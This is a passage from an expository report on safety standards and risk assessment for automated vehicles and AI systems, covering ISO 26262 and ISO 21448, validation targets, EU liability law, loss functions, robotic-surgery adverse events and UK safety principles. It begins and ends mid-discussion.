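The method reveals uncertainty that pooling had hidden, and engineers can use the results to decide where to collect more data or restrict driving. The results still depend on the choice of situations, the assumptions made before seeing any data, and the accuracy of the labels. If the software had wrongly labelled 22 people seen on clear days as seen in fog, the apparent detection rate in fog would have risen from 23% to about 43%. The method also gives no estimate for situations that nobody has defined.

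Splitting the mileage by driving conditions leaves less evidence about each combination of them. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and road works, produce 1,024 combinations. If Waymo's 270 million miles were spread evenly over them, each would have about 264,000 miles. That is less than one-tenth of the distance needed to show that even the rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers, and about one-thousandth of the distance needed for deaths.

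## ISO 21448 and requirements for hazards not yet identified

When test miles are spread over a thousand combinations of conditions, each combination gets too few to show that a car is safe in it. A developer therefore also needs requirements that specify what the car must do, precisely enough for a test to show when it falls short. Two voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, while ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault.

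### How ISO 26262 sets a level

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 start from a hazard, such as a car leaving its lane, and list the situations in which a fault could cause it. They then rate each situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in that situation, regardless of how likely the fault is. Controllability, rated from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), is how well the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm.

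A table converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the table to a sum of the class numbers: a sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and the maximum of 10 gives D. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), an airbag that inflates for no reason is a level D hazard, failure of the brake lights is level B, and failure of both rear lights is level A.

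The level determines how rigorously engineers must work. At level C, graceful degradation, in which the system carries on with fewer functions, is the only method ISO 26262 highly recommends for handling software errors. At level D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which a separate system does the same job (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017).

Suppose a fault weakens the brakes of a driverless taxi just enough to be dangerous on icy slopes. A crash there could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Nobody in the car can take over, so the controllability is C3. The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) then depends only on how often the taxi drives on icy slopes.

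| Exposure to icy slopes | Sum of the classes | Level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | A |
| E2 (low) | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | B |
| E3 (medium) | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | C |
| E4 (high) | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

A company that has driven only in Phoenix and plans to open in a mountain town may not know which row applies. As far as it knows, the number could be anywhere on the scale, and whether the taxi gets a second braking system may depend on it.

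For many hazards, uncertainty about exposure makes no difference, because engineers must assign each hazard the highest level that any situation produces. NHTSA applied ISO 26262 to a system that keeps a car in its lane, using 48 driving situations and five hazards. It rated all five hazards level D for cars that have no driver or whose driver may not be paying attention. Leaving the lane can kill people on an ordinary highway, where such cars spend much of their time, so the frequency of icy roads hardly matters. Exposure is decisive for hazards that are dangerous only in unusual conditions, which are the conditions developers have the least data on.

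The controllability rating has also become less informative. NHTSA found no clear guidance on rating controllability for highly automated cars and chose C3 for all of them, so the rating no longer distinguishes a car with a good backup system from one without. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding evidence on whether the car can fall back on another system and whether people around it can predict what it will do. This would restore some of the lost information but would not address uncertain exposure, which the proposal deliberately leaves as a separate rating.

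### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

ISO 26262's table resembles a risk matrix, a grid that converts classes of probability and severity into a rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argued that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Cox concluded that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when more severe hazards tend to be less frequent.

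Suppose a risk matrix classes annual probabilities above 1 in 1,000 and harms above 10 units as high. A hazard is red if both its probability and its harm are high, and yellow if only one is. A hazard with a probability of 1.1 in 1,000 and a harm of 11 units is red, although its expected harm is only about 0.012 units a year. A hazard with a probability of 0.9 in 1,000 and a harm of 1,000 units is yellow, and its expected harm is 0.9 units a year, about 74 times as high.

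ISO 26262 in effect adds up classes, which works better than this. If each step up in class stands for a tenfold increase, adding the classes is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But each class still covers a tenfold range, so with three such classes and equally frequent faults, two hazards at the same level could differ almost a thousandfold in expected harm, and a hazard could have almost 100 times the expected harm of one a level above it. These are extreme cases, and nobody can calculate how often they occur because ISO 26262 doesn't assign numbers to severity.

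Defenders of such tables can reply that engineers rarely have the numbers a proper calculation needs, and that a made-up probability of 0.0009 is no better than the word "rare". They can also point out that ISO 26262 uses its levels to decide how much care each hazard deserves, not to rank hazards for a limited budget. Both replies have some merit. A team that treats a level C hazard as level D wastes money but doesn't make the car more dangerous.

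The replies don't justify hiding the uncertainty, though. An engineer who thinks a hazard's expected harm is between 0.001 and 1 unit a year can write down that range. A single rating of "medium" doesn't show that the true value might be a thousand times the low end of the range.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make a system depart from it. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that a system without such faults can still behave dangerously, for example because it perceives its surroundings incorrectly, and mentions machine learning in particular. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. This can be a gap in the specification, such as a missing uncommon road sign, or a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor.

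A triggering condition is whatever in the surroundings activates the insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the recognition software, and the triggering condition is the circumstances that made this sign look like a vehicle. ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, so its scope would include both the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin and the overloaded staff in San Francisco.

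ISO 21448 defines risk in the same way as the EU's AI Act and mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating it (*Risk Management Core*, 2023). However, it differs in a way that matters for rare conditions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers can set a dangerous behaviour aside mainly if the hazards it creates are generally controllable or harmless. Rarity alone is not one of these reasons, and the analysis isn't limited to the operational design domain. Even a hazard that ISO 26262 would rate QM still needs a justification under ISO 21448, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends giving it as risk limits and test targets.

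### Four areas and the search for triggering conditions

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A developer tries to move scenarios out of area 3 (unknown and hazardous) by discovering them, and out of area 2 (known and hazardous) by changing the system or restricting its use. The developer does not have to search for scenarios in area 4, which are unknown but not hazardous.

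In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the standard's 2019 predecessor to a generic system that steers a car on highways while a driver stays ready to take over. Without road tests or simulations, they identified 59 possible triggering events from limits of the system, 22 from foreseeable misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures.

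Some of these came from an official US database of fatal crashes, whose codes record details such as swerving drivers and crosswinds. An automated car may follow the vehicle in front where lane markings are missing. The code for swerving drivers led Becker and colleagues to ask what happens if that vehicle is weaving across the road, and they suggested checking its path against nearby landmarks. Using the database this way takes little effort and lets developers learn from other people's accidents. But the database describes crashes in ordinary traffic, so it is unlikely to contain a conflict between two software rules like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall.

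The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed combine road tests with simulation. A road test may turn up a new kind of scenario by luck, and engineers can then simulate hundreds of variations on it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that automates part of this work. The software generates layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages, runs them in a simulator, and flags a layout as an area 3 discovery if the navigation software breaks a safety limit. Such a search can find a dangerous arrangement that nobody had tried, but it can only arrange things that the simulator contains.

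The experts agreed that a developer is unlikely ever to find every unknown hazardous scenario (area 3). ISO 21448 therefore also requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. To gather this evidence, it recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets of vehicles over long periods.

### From traffic statistics to a validation target

The acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk at which a developer may release the system. The validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the system meets this criterion, such as a certain number of hours without dangerous behaviour. Betschinske and colleagues show how to get from the criterion to the target using an example from ISO 21448, an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason, which may cause a rear-end collision.

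The example requires that the system brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles together drive *M* kilometres a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

Both numbers are uncertain, so the standard suggests using the highest plausible *M* and the lowest plausible *A*, which gives the strictest result. Suppose *M* is between 90 and 110 billion kilometres and *A* is between 40,000 and 50,000. These cautious values give one collision per 2.75 million kilometres, compared with one per 2.2 million for the middle values. An optional safety factor of 2 raises the requirement to 5.5 million kilometres between false alarms. The zero-failure bound then gives a validation target of about 16.5 million kilometres without a false alarm, compared with 6.7 million for the middle values with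 no safety factor.

Even the cautious figure depends on a debatable comparison. The comparison is too strict in one respect, because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. Betschinske and colleagues point out that it is too lenient in another, because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision and so saves fewer people than the comparison assumes.

Because the same calculation is impractical for highly automated cars, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the amount of test driving. They found that every method had substantial gaps and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

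An acceptance criterion can also be set without a probability. ISO gives the example of a lane-keeping system that might steer when it shouldn't. The developer could limit how strongly the system steers, so that a mistake would disturb the car no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. This limits the severity of a mistake whatever its cause or frequency, provided that a driver is holding the wheel.

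### Standing water as a testable requirement

The flooded road in San Antonio shows how a discovery becomes a requirement. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo describes the defect in terms close to those of ISO 21448. On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The flooded lane is the triggering condition, and the inadequate response is the insufficiency. The filing gives no cause, so the insufficiency could be a gap in the specification, a poor estimate of the water's depth, or both.

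"Drive safely near floods" doesn't work as a requirement, because no test could show that a car had failed it. An engineer might instead require a car to stop before reaching any water that it can't confirm is shallower than 15 centimetres. This would apply on roads with a speed limit of 40 mph or more, and the car would have to brake no harder than 3 metres per second squared, to protect the cars behind. These numbers are illustrative.

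The requirement for the whole car determines what its parts must achieve. At 40 mph, a car travels about 9 metres during a reaction time of half a second and another 53 while braking, so its sensors must detect the water from at least 62 metres away. If they can reliably detect it only from 40 metres, the car must drive no faster than about 31 mph wherever there might be a flood. Engineers can test both the detection distance and the maximum speed on a closed track.

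*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers usually turn a triggering condition into a test. They start from the design domain and the triggering condition, write a scenario, and then specify its details, such as the water depth, the light and the car's speed.

Repeated trials of such a scenario must vary. Suppose the target is to recognise 95% of floods, and the car recognises 99% in daylight but 60% at night. If 90% of the trials are in daylight, the car will recognise about 95.1% overall and pass. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviewed earlier work on performance targets and found none that examined whether a system that meets a target under one triggering condition also meets it under another.

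### Writing a requirement when both numbers are ranges

The engineer still has to decide how strict the requirement should be. Suppose that without any change, a fleet would drive into deep water between 0.1 and 10 times per million miles, and each incident would cause between 1 and 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then between 0.1 and 1,000 units per million miles. If the acceptance criterion allows 1 unit per million miles, the fleet may already meet it, or it may have to avoid 99.9% of these incidents.

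One solution is to design for the upper bound. The developer then has to show that the car avoids 99.9% of incidents, and this takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true values are in the middle of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, at 1 incident and 10 units, avoiding 90% would have been enough, and 29 trials could have shown it. In that case, the developer has paid for about a hundred times as many tests as necessary and may have delayed a car that would have saved lives. The upper bound is also a guess, and 100 units may be too low if a flooded underpass could drown a busload of people.

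A single upper bound is especially restrictive when conditions differ. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a driving model can tolerate and found that one overall limit was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. It proposed a separate noise limit for each scenario, combined with a cap on the share of severe failures. The cap is useful because an average doesn't show how severe individual failures are. A car that always strays one metre from its path has the same average error as one that strays half a metre 95% of the time and 10.5 metres the rest of the time, but the second is far more likely to hit someone. Separate limits require enough data about each scenario and a way to tell which scenario the car is in.

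Another solution is to restrict the operational design domain, as Waymo did within hours of the flood. If weather forecasts keep the cars away from 90% of floods, the top of the range falls from 1,000 to 100 units, and the car has to avoid only 99% of the remaining incidents, which takes about 300 trials to demonstrate. But if only one in 50 of the hours flagged by the forecast brings a flood, passengers lose 49 hours of safe travel for each dangerous hour they avoid, and some of them will drive themselves instead.

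A requirement can also specify a safe response regardless of the cause of the hazard. For example, the car must not drive onto a surface unless it has positive evidence that the surface will bear its weight. This covers water, sinkholes and fresh concrete, even if the engineers forgot to list them, and doesn't require an estimate of how common they are. However, the car may also stop needlessly for a shadow or a wet patch. If each needless stop causes 0.001 units of harm on average, one such stop per 1,000 miles uses up the whole allowance of 1 unit per million miles.

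Finally, the developer can release the car, monitor it, and agree in advance on the event that will stop the service. This is the only approach that improves the estimates, but the public bears the risk while the developer learns. If a fleet drives half a million miles a day at the upper rate of 10 incidents per million miles, and the company takes a day to detect the first incident and halt the cars, about five more will happen. At 100 units each, the six incidents total about 600 units. Like a software update, a stopping rule offers little protection if the first incident is a disaster.

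| Requirement | What the developer has to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design for the upper bound | A credible worst value for both probability and severity | Heavy testing, delay, possibly no release |
| Restrict the design domain | Where and when the hazard is likely | Lost service, including on safe days |
| Safe response whatever the cause | A response that is safer than carrying on | Needless stops |
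| Monitoring and a stopping rule | Which events to count, and how fast the fleet can stop | Harm before the rule takes effect |

The ratio and regret formulas don't help much with this choice, because they compare designs over regimes that somebody has already listed. For a hazard that nobody has identified, only a general safe response can prevent the first accident, and only monitoring can reveal that the hazard exists. A sensible developer would use both from the start and add restrictions and upper bounds as hazards become known.

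### Deriving the permitted conditions from data

How well a restriction works depends on where its boundary is drawn. Experts usually describe a design domain by a range for each condition, such as rain up to 10 millimetres an hour and driving by day or night. These ranges permit heavy rain at night even if the developer has tested heavy rain only by day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, instead draws the boundary around recorded combinations of conditions.

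Each recorded condition *i* gives any new condition *x* a score *α<sub>i</sub>(x)* between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between them grows. The method combines the scores into one:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\alpha_i(x)\right)$$

A condition belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. Suppose the developer has recorded driving in rain of 2 and 4 millimetres an hour, and each record gives a score of 0.61 to rain that differs from it by 1 millimetre and 0.14 to rain that differs by 2. Rain of 3 millimetres gets 0.61 from each record, and its combined score is about 0.85. Rain of 6 millimetres gets 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 3 millimetres and excludes 6. If the developer knows that rain of 5 millimetres is outside the domain, the method makes the nearest record's score fall faster as the difference grows, until the combined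 score at 5 millimetres is below 0.5.

To set the threshold, the developer holds back some of the recorded conditions and decides what share of them the domain may wrongly exclude. This limits needless restrictions, but it doesn't limit how often the domain wrongly includes a dangerous condition. The developer still has to choose which variables to record. If the cars log rainfall but not the depth of water on the road, the data can't distinguish a road flooded by a burst pipe on a dry day from a dry road. The method is therefore a good check on combinations that experts overlook, but it can't replace a search for missing variables.

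### Standards and UN rules under revision

ISO's catalogue lists *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) as "to be revised". *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the table of levels, entered the same stage in July 2024. Both standards remain valid until ISO replaces them.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can later turn into a full standard. ISO 21448 began the same way, as a 2019 specification that covered only systems that assist a driver. The 2022 standard extended the scope to every level of automation.

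The United Nations rules are at an earlier stage. Countries have six months, ending in late January 2027, to object to the draft of UN Regulation No. 185.

### The legal limit of the duty to foresee

ISO 21448 requires developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver falling asleep while supervising an automated system, but not deliberate tampering. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase, which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that one could reasonably expect from the way people behave or from the product's contact with other systems, whether or not those use AI. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 9 will require providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to evaluate the risks of such misuse. The Act largely leaves cars to the separate law on vehicle approval, so this duty matters more for products like hospital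 software.

A nurse who takes the absence of a sepsis alert as proof that a patient is well is misusing the alert in a way that any provider could foresee. The provider's duty covers only what is reasonably foreseeable, so it doesn't extend to a condition that no reasonable provider would have thought of. Someone other than the provider has to bear any harm that such a condition causes.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, partly closes this gap. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under Article 11, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the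 time. That time includes the period when the product was still under the manufacturer's control, for example through software updates.

This defence depends on the knowledge available to the world, so a manufacturer cannot rely on it just because its own engineers did not think of a hazard. A manufacturer whose car drove into a flood would be unlikely to succeed with it, since everyone knows that roads flood and a track test could have exposed the fault. The defence is more plausible for a failure that no existing test method could have revealed. Even then, it becomes weaker once a first accident has made the defect discoverable and the manufacturer can still send an update.

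Article 18 allows member states to remove the defence, so that a manufacturer has to pay for harm even if nobody could have discovered the defect. A state that already has such a rule can keep it by notifying the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can introduce a new rule only for specific categories of products, and the rule must be proportionate and serve the public interest. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines.

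## How society sets the cost of harm

Liability law determines who pays after a product has hurt someone. Before that, someone has to decide how bad each possible outcome would be, because calculating an expected cost requires that figure. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how bad an outcome would be, often because it would harm some of them more than others.

### Three views of one loan

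Simpa Networks, a company in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, supplies solar panels to villagers who can't afford to buy them outright. A customer makes a small down payment and then pays for electricity in advance, typically 30 days at a time. The customer owns the panel after two or three years of payments, but Simpa takes it back if the payments stop for long enough. Gerard, Rao and colleagues trained a model to predict from the application form who would keep paying (*Predictive Modeling of Customer Repayment for Sustainable Pay-As-You-Go Solar Power*).

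Varshney, who worked on that project, later used it with Alemzadeh to show that the cost of an error depends on who is assessing it. The applicant wants a loan regardless of how likely they seem to repay it. The lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay. Society also wants fair treatment for groups defined by gender or religion. The table gives invented costs for the applicant and the lender.

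| Decision and result | Cost to the applicant | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, stops paying | 0 | 3 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 1 | 1 |
| Refused, would have stopped paying | 1 | 0 |

Training normally penalises wrong predictions, which here are the second and third rows. This matches the lender's interests fairly well but not the applicant's, because the applicant loses as much from a correct refusal as from a mistaken one.

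In a test on 1,903 later customers, 18% were bad payers. Gerard and colleagues calculated that the model could have cut this share to 12.5% while accepting about 70% of the customers. For every 1,000 customers, Simpa would then have turned away about 92 bad payers and 208 good ones. At the costs in the table, Simpa's total would fall from 540 units to about 470, but the applicants' total would rise from 0 to 300, which raises the combined total from 540 to about 770. The combined total would fall only if a refusal cost an applicant less than about 0.23 units instead of 1.

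Simpa's records can't be used to determine which figure is right, because Gerard and colleagues had data only on people the company had approved, not on how refused applicants fared. Many villagers without solar power use kerosene lamps, which the study describes as unhealthy and unsafe.

The form also asked for the applicant's surname, which in that region is a strong indicator of religion and caste. According to Varshney and Alemzadeh, using surnames made the predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. A reliable payer whose surname predicted default would be penalized for other people's defaults, even if, as a lender could argue, better predictions reduce losses and make loans cheaper for everyone else. Deleting the surname doesn't guarantee fairness, because other answers on the form may reveal the same information, so Varshney and Alemzadeh would add a fairness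 rule as a safety reserve.

Society's loss function is *L(x, h(x), y)*, where *x* includes who the applicant is, instead of the usual *L(h(x), y)*. A developer who leaves out the extra *x* assumes, perhaps without noticing, that an error is equally harmful whoever suffers it. In his talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney described choosing a loss function as eliciting society's values and encoding them for the algorithm. That seems right as an aim, but it doesn't establish who may speak for society. If nobody asks, the loss function will usually reflect the values of whoever ordered the model.

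### Grading severity from accident reports

A loan application has four possible results, so the parties could debate how harmful each one is. A surgical robot operates inside a moving body, under the control of a surgeon who may act unexpectedly. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes of such a system, let alone ask people how harmful each one is. They suggest estimating severity from records of past accidents.

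In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to search 2.9 million reports on medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration received from 2000 to 2013. The software found 10,624 reports about surgical robots and extracted from their free text what had gone wrong, whether the patient was hurt and what the surgeons did next. Of these reports, 144 were labelled as deaths, 1,391 as injuries and 8,061 as malfunctions, and the other 1,028 had a different label or none. US surgeons carried out about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period.

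These labels form a crude scale of severity. The surgeons' response provides a second scale, because restarting the robot is less serious than switching to another technique to finish the operation.

| Malfunction | Reports | Patient injured or killed | Surgeons changed technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 4% | 62% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 7% | 53% |
| Instrument operates unintentionally | 1,078 | 5% | 9% |
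| Broken pieces fall into the patient | 1,557 | 8% | 2% |
| Electrical sparks or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 17% | 2% |

The two scales give quite different rankings. Sparks are the most likely to injure the patient but hardly ever make surgeons abandon the robot. The reverse is true of system errors, partly because the robot's safety mechanisms raise these errors when they detect a problem. Some of those interruptions presumably prevented something worse. To turn the table into a loss function, somebody would have to decide how many interrupted operations are as bad as one burn.

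The reports also omit many malfunctions. Individual hospitals had found malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, more than six times the 0.46% implied by the federal reports. At the hospitals' rate, there would have been about 52,000 malfunctions. If every injury and death was still reported, the share of incidents that harmed a patient falls from 14% to about 3%. A developer who estimated severity from the reports alone would then think a malfunction was nearly five times as likely to harm a patient as it really is.

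But injuries are missing too, which pushes the error the other way. At least 160 reports labeled "malfunction" or "other" described an injured patient. The reported rate of injury and death was 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%. Many complications have nothing to do with the robot, so this gap doesn't measure how many reports are missing. The robot may not have caused every reported death either. The reporters attributed half of the 86 deaths reported before 2013 to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for almost a third.

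Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls their data the most comprehensive on adverse events. The data are a good guide to which known malfunctions deserve attention first, but they contain much less information about a robot that has learned to stitch by itself, because the robots in the reports followed the surgeon's hand movements.

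### The value of a statistical life

Deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths and injuries requires a monetary value for them as well as a count. Economists estimate this value from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. It applies to small risks spread over many people, not to certain death for one person.

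At a value of 10 million dollars per death prevented, a safety fix that costs 20 million dollars is worth buying if it prevents at least two expected deaths. This rule is useful for a crash barrier on a road with a long accident record. For a fault in a new machine, the engineers may only be able to say that the fix will prevent between 0.1 and 10 expected deaths. The benefit is then between 1 million and 100 million dollars, so they can't tell whether the fix is worth its cost.

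As with the rare accident and the common error, the answer depends on how the analyst reduces the range to one number. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one death, which is too few to justify the fix. The average is about five deaths if every value is equally likely, which is enough. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is 2.15 deaths, which is barely enough.

A developer can still use the calculation to estimate what better information would be worth. Under the last assumption, buying the fix immediately has an expected net benefit of about $1.5 million. If the developer could first learn how many deaths the fix would prevent, they would buy it only if the number was more than two, and the expected net benefit would rise to about $10.4 million. A study that removed the uncertainty would therefore be worth almost $9 million, provided that nobody was exposed to the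 fault in the meantime.

### The British limits on the risk of death

In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out a method that relies less on prices. It starts with limits on the risk to any one person.

| Chance of death per year | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable except for unusual groups |
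| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if reduced as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The limit is ten times stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them in the wider interest of society. HSE chose one in a million as the lower boundary because that risk is tiny compared with the ordinary dangers of life. Between the boundaries, an employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For this comparison, the guide valued preventing a death at about 1 million pounds.

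HSE added a separate limit for disasters. An accident that could kill 50 or more people should have an estimated frequency of no more than one in 5,000 per year. The figure came from studies of Canvey Island, where homes stood near a cluster of oil, gas and chemical plants on the Thames estuary. HSE explained that the individual limits rarely decide a case, because hazards dangerous enough to reach them also cause public concern, which often influences the decision far more.

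Under these limits, an employer can't justify a one-in-500 risk to a few workers by pointing to a large benefit to everyone else. But the limits are still hard to apply when the estimated risk spans a wide range. If the risk to people living near a new machine is somewhere between one in 10 million and one in 1,000, it could fall into any of the categories that apply to the public.

Nobody could confirm the disaster limit by waiting, either, because by the zero-failure bound it would take about 15,000 accident-free years at one plant to show with 95% confidence that the frequency is below one in 5,000 a year. The assessor has to calculate the frequency from a model of how accidents happen. It is also unclear what would count as one plant for a car fleet. If each of 20 cities had its own fleet exactly at the limit, and the fleets failed independently, Britain could expect such a disaster about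 once every 250 years. If one software fault could affect all 20 fleets at once, it would make more sense to set a single limit for the whole country.

### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, but sets neither a price on harm nor a numerical limit. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without. The minister responsible for transport must consider the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

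The bodies that review the law in England, Wales and Scotland considered three standards for automated vehicles: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed about the rest. When the government later proposed the careful and competent driver standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives this history and the draft principles.

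The government published the draft on 17 June 2026 and accepted comments until 9 September, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The department must now analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the industry body techUK). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the statement to reach Parliament in 2027. The government also aims to have the whole Act working that year, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

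Most of the draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather. The department chose the minimum standard that the Act allows, equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. It argues that nobody has defined a higher one, that the UN rules use the same idea, and that extra requirements would delay cars that could save lives. techUK agrees and says the standard is materially higher than that of the average driver.

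The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, for two sound reasons. No company runs self-driving cars at scale in Britain, so there isn't enough mileage to test such a target, and collision figures arrive too late for a decision made before the cars are on the road. Comparing the cars with careful drivers instead of average ones would take even more evidence. If careful drivers cover 80% of all miles but account for only half of the deaths, their death rate is 62.5% of the average. Showing that a car does no worse than they do would take 1.6 times as many miles without a death, or 440 million instead of 275 million at the US rate.

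An examiner can apply a standard of behaviour without knowing the probability or severity of a harm. For example, a careful driver doesn't enter water that may be too deep, so the examiner can fail a car that does, without estimating how often roads flood or how severe a harm drowning is. The standard reflects the balance between safety and convenience that people already expect of each other on the road.

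The standard of a careful and competent driver works less well where no human driver has been in the same position. The department believes that if each vehicle meets this standard, the fleet will be equally safe. The San Francisco blackout is evidence against this, since each Waymo car followed a cautious procedure and the fleet still blocked streets. A car that waits at a dark junction for advice from shared remote staff can lengthen the wait for hundreds of others, which a human driver doesn't do. The government would need a separate test for such failures, perhaps a limit on how many cars may depend on the same remote staff.

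### How safe people want automated cars to be

The standard also has to satisfy people who will share the road with automated cars. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* (Suraci) reports a December 2024 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Only 3.7% would use an automated car that was slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. This rose to 36.8% if the car was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer, and about three-quarters if it was much safer.

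These answers suggest that a car which only just met the draft standard would put off most potential passengers. The question was hypothetical, though, and respondents may have taken "slightly safer" more as reassurance than as a quantity. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled when the expected reduction in deaths and serious injuries was 10% rather than zero.

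For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in total in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants generally accepted "careful and competent" as a standard for automated cars, but only once they understood that it meant better than average. Many found the phrase vague, and one driver said 15 people would have 15 different opinions about what it meant. A non-driver in Leicester thought automated cars deserved some of the leniency that human drivers get, since nobody bans all drivers after one accident.

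The workshop participants were not a representative sample. The consultancy DG Cities was involved in both the workshops and the surveys, so the two sets of findings aren't independent, but they agree that matching the average driver would not be enough.

A stricter safety standard's effect on public support could matter more than the extra safety. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year. Suppose automated cars did a tenth of the driving and halved the death rate, saving 80 lives a year. A stricter standard that cut the death rate by 60% would save 96, but if it delayed the cars by a year, the extra lives saved would take five years to make up for the delay. If the stricter standard also persuaded twice as many people to use the cars, they would save 192 lives a year and make up for the delay in less than nine months. The department considers delay the larger danger. The surveys are a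 reason to doubt that, although people may not act as they tell surveys they will.

### Whether a total hides who bears the harm

Suppose a software update makes automated cars brake less abruptly. Each year it prevents the deaths of ten passengers in rear-end collisions and causes the deaths of four pedestrians. Total deaths fall by six, so at 10 million dollars per death the update is worth 60 million dollars a year.

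Defenders of the total can point out that it gives every life the same weight. Rejecting the update would let ten people die to save four, and the ten have families too. Most people are both passengers and pedestrians at different times, so the update may lower nearly everyone's own risk. If pedestrians as a group are still worse off, the government could spend part of the gain on safer crossings.

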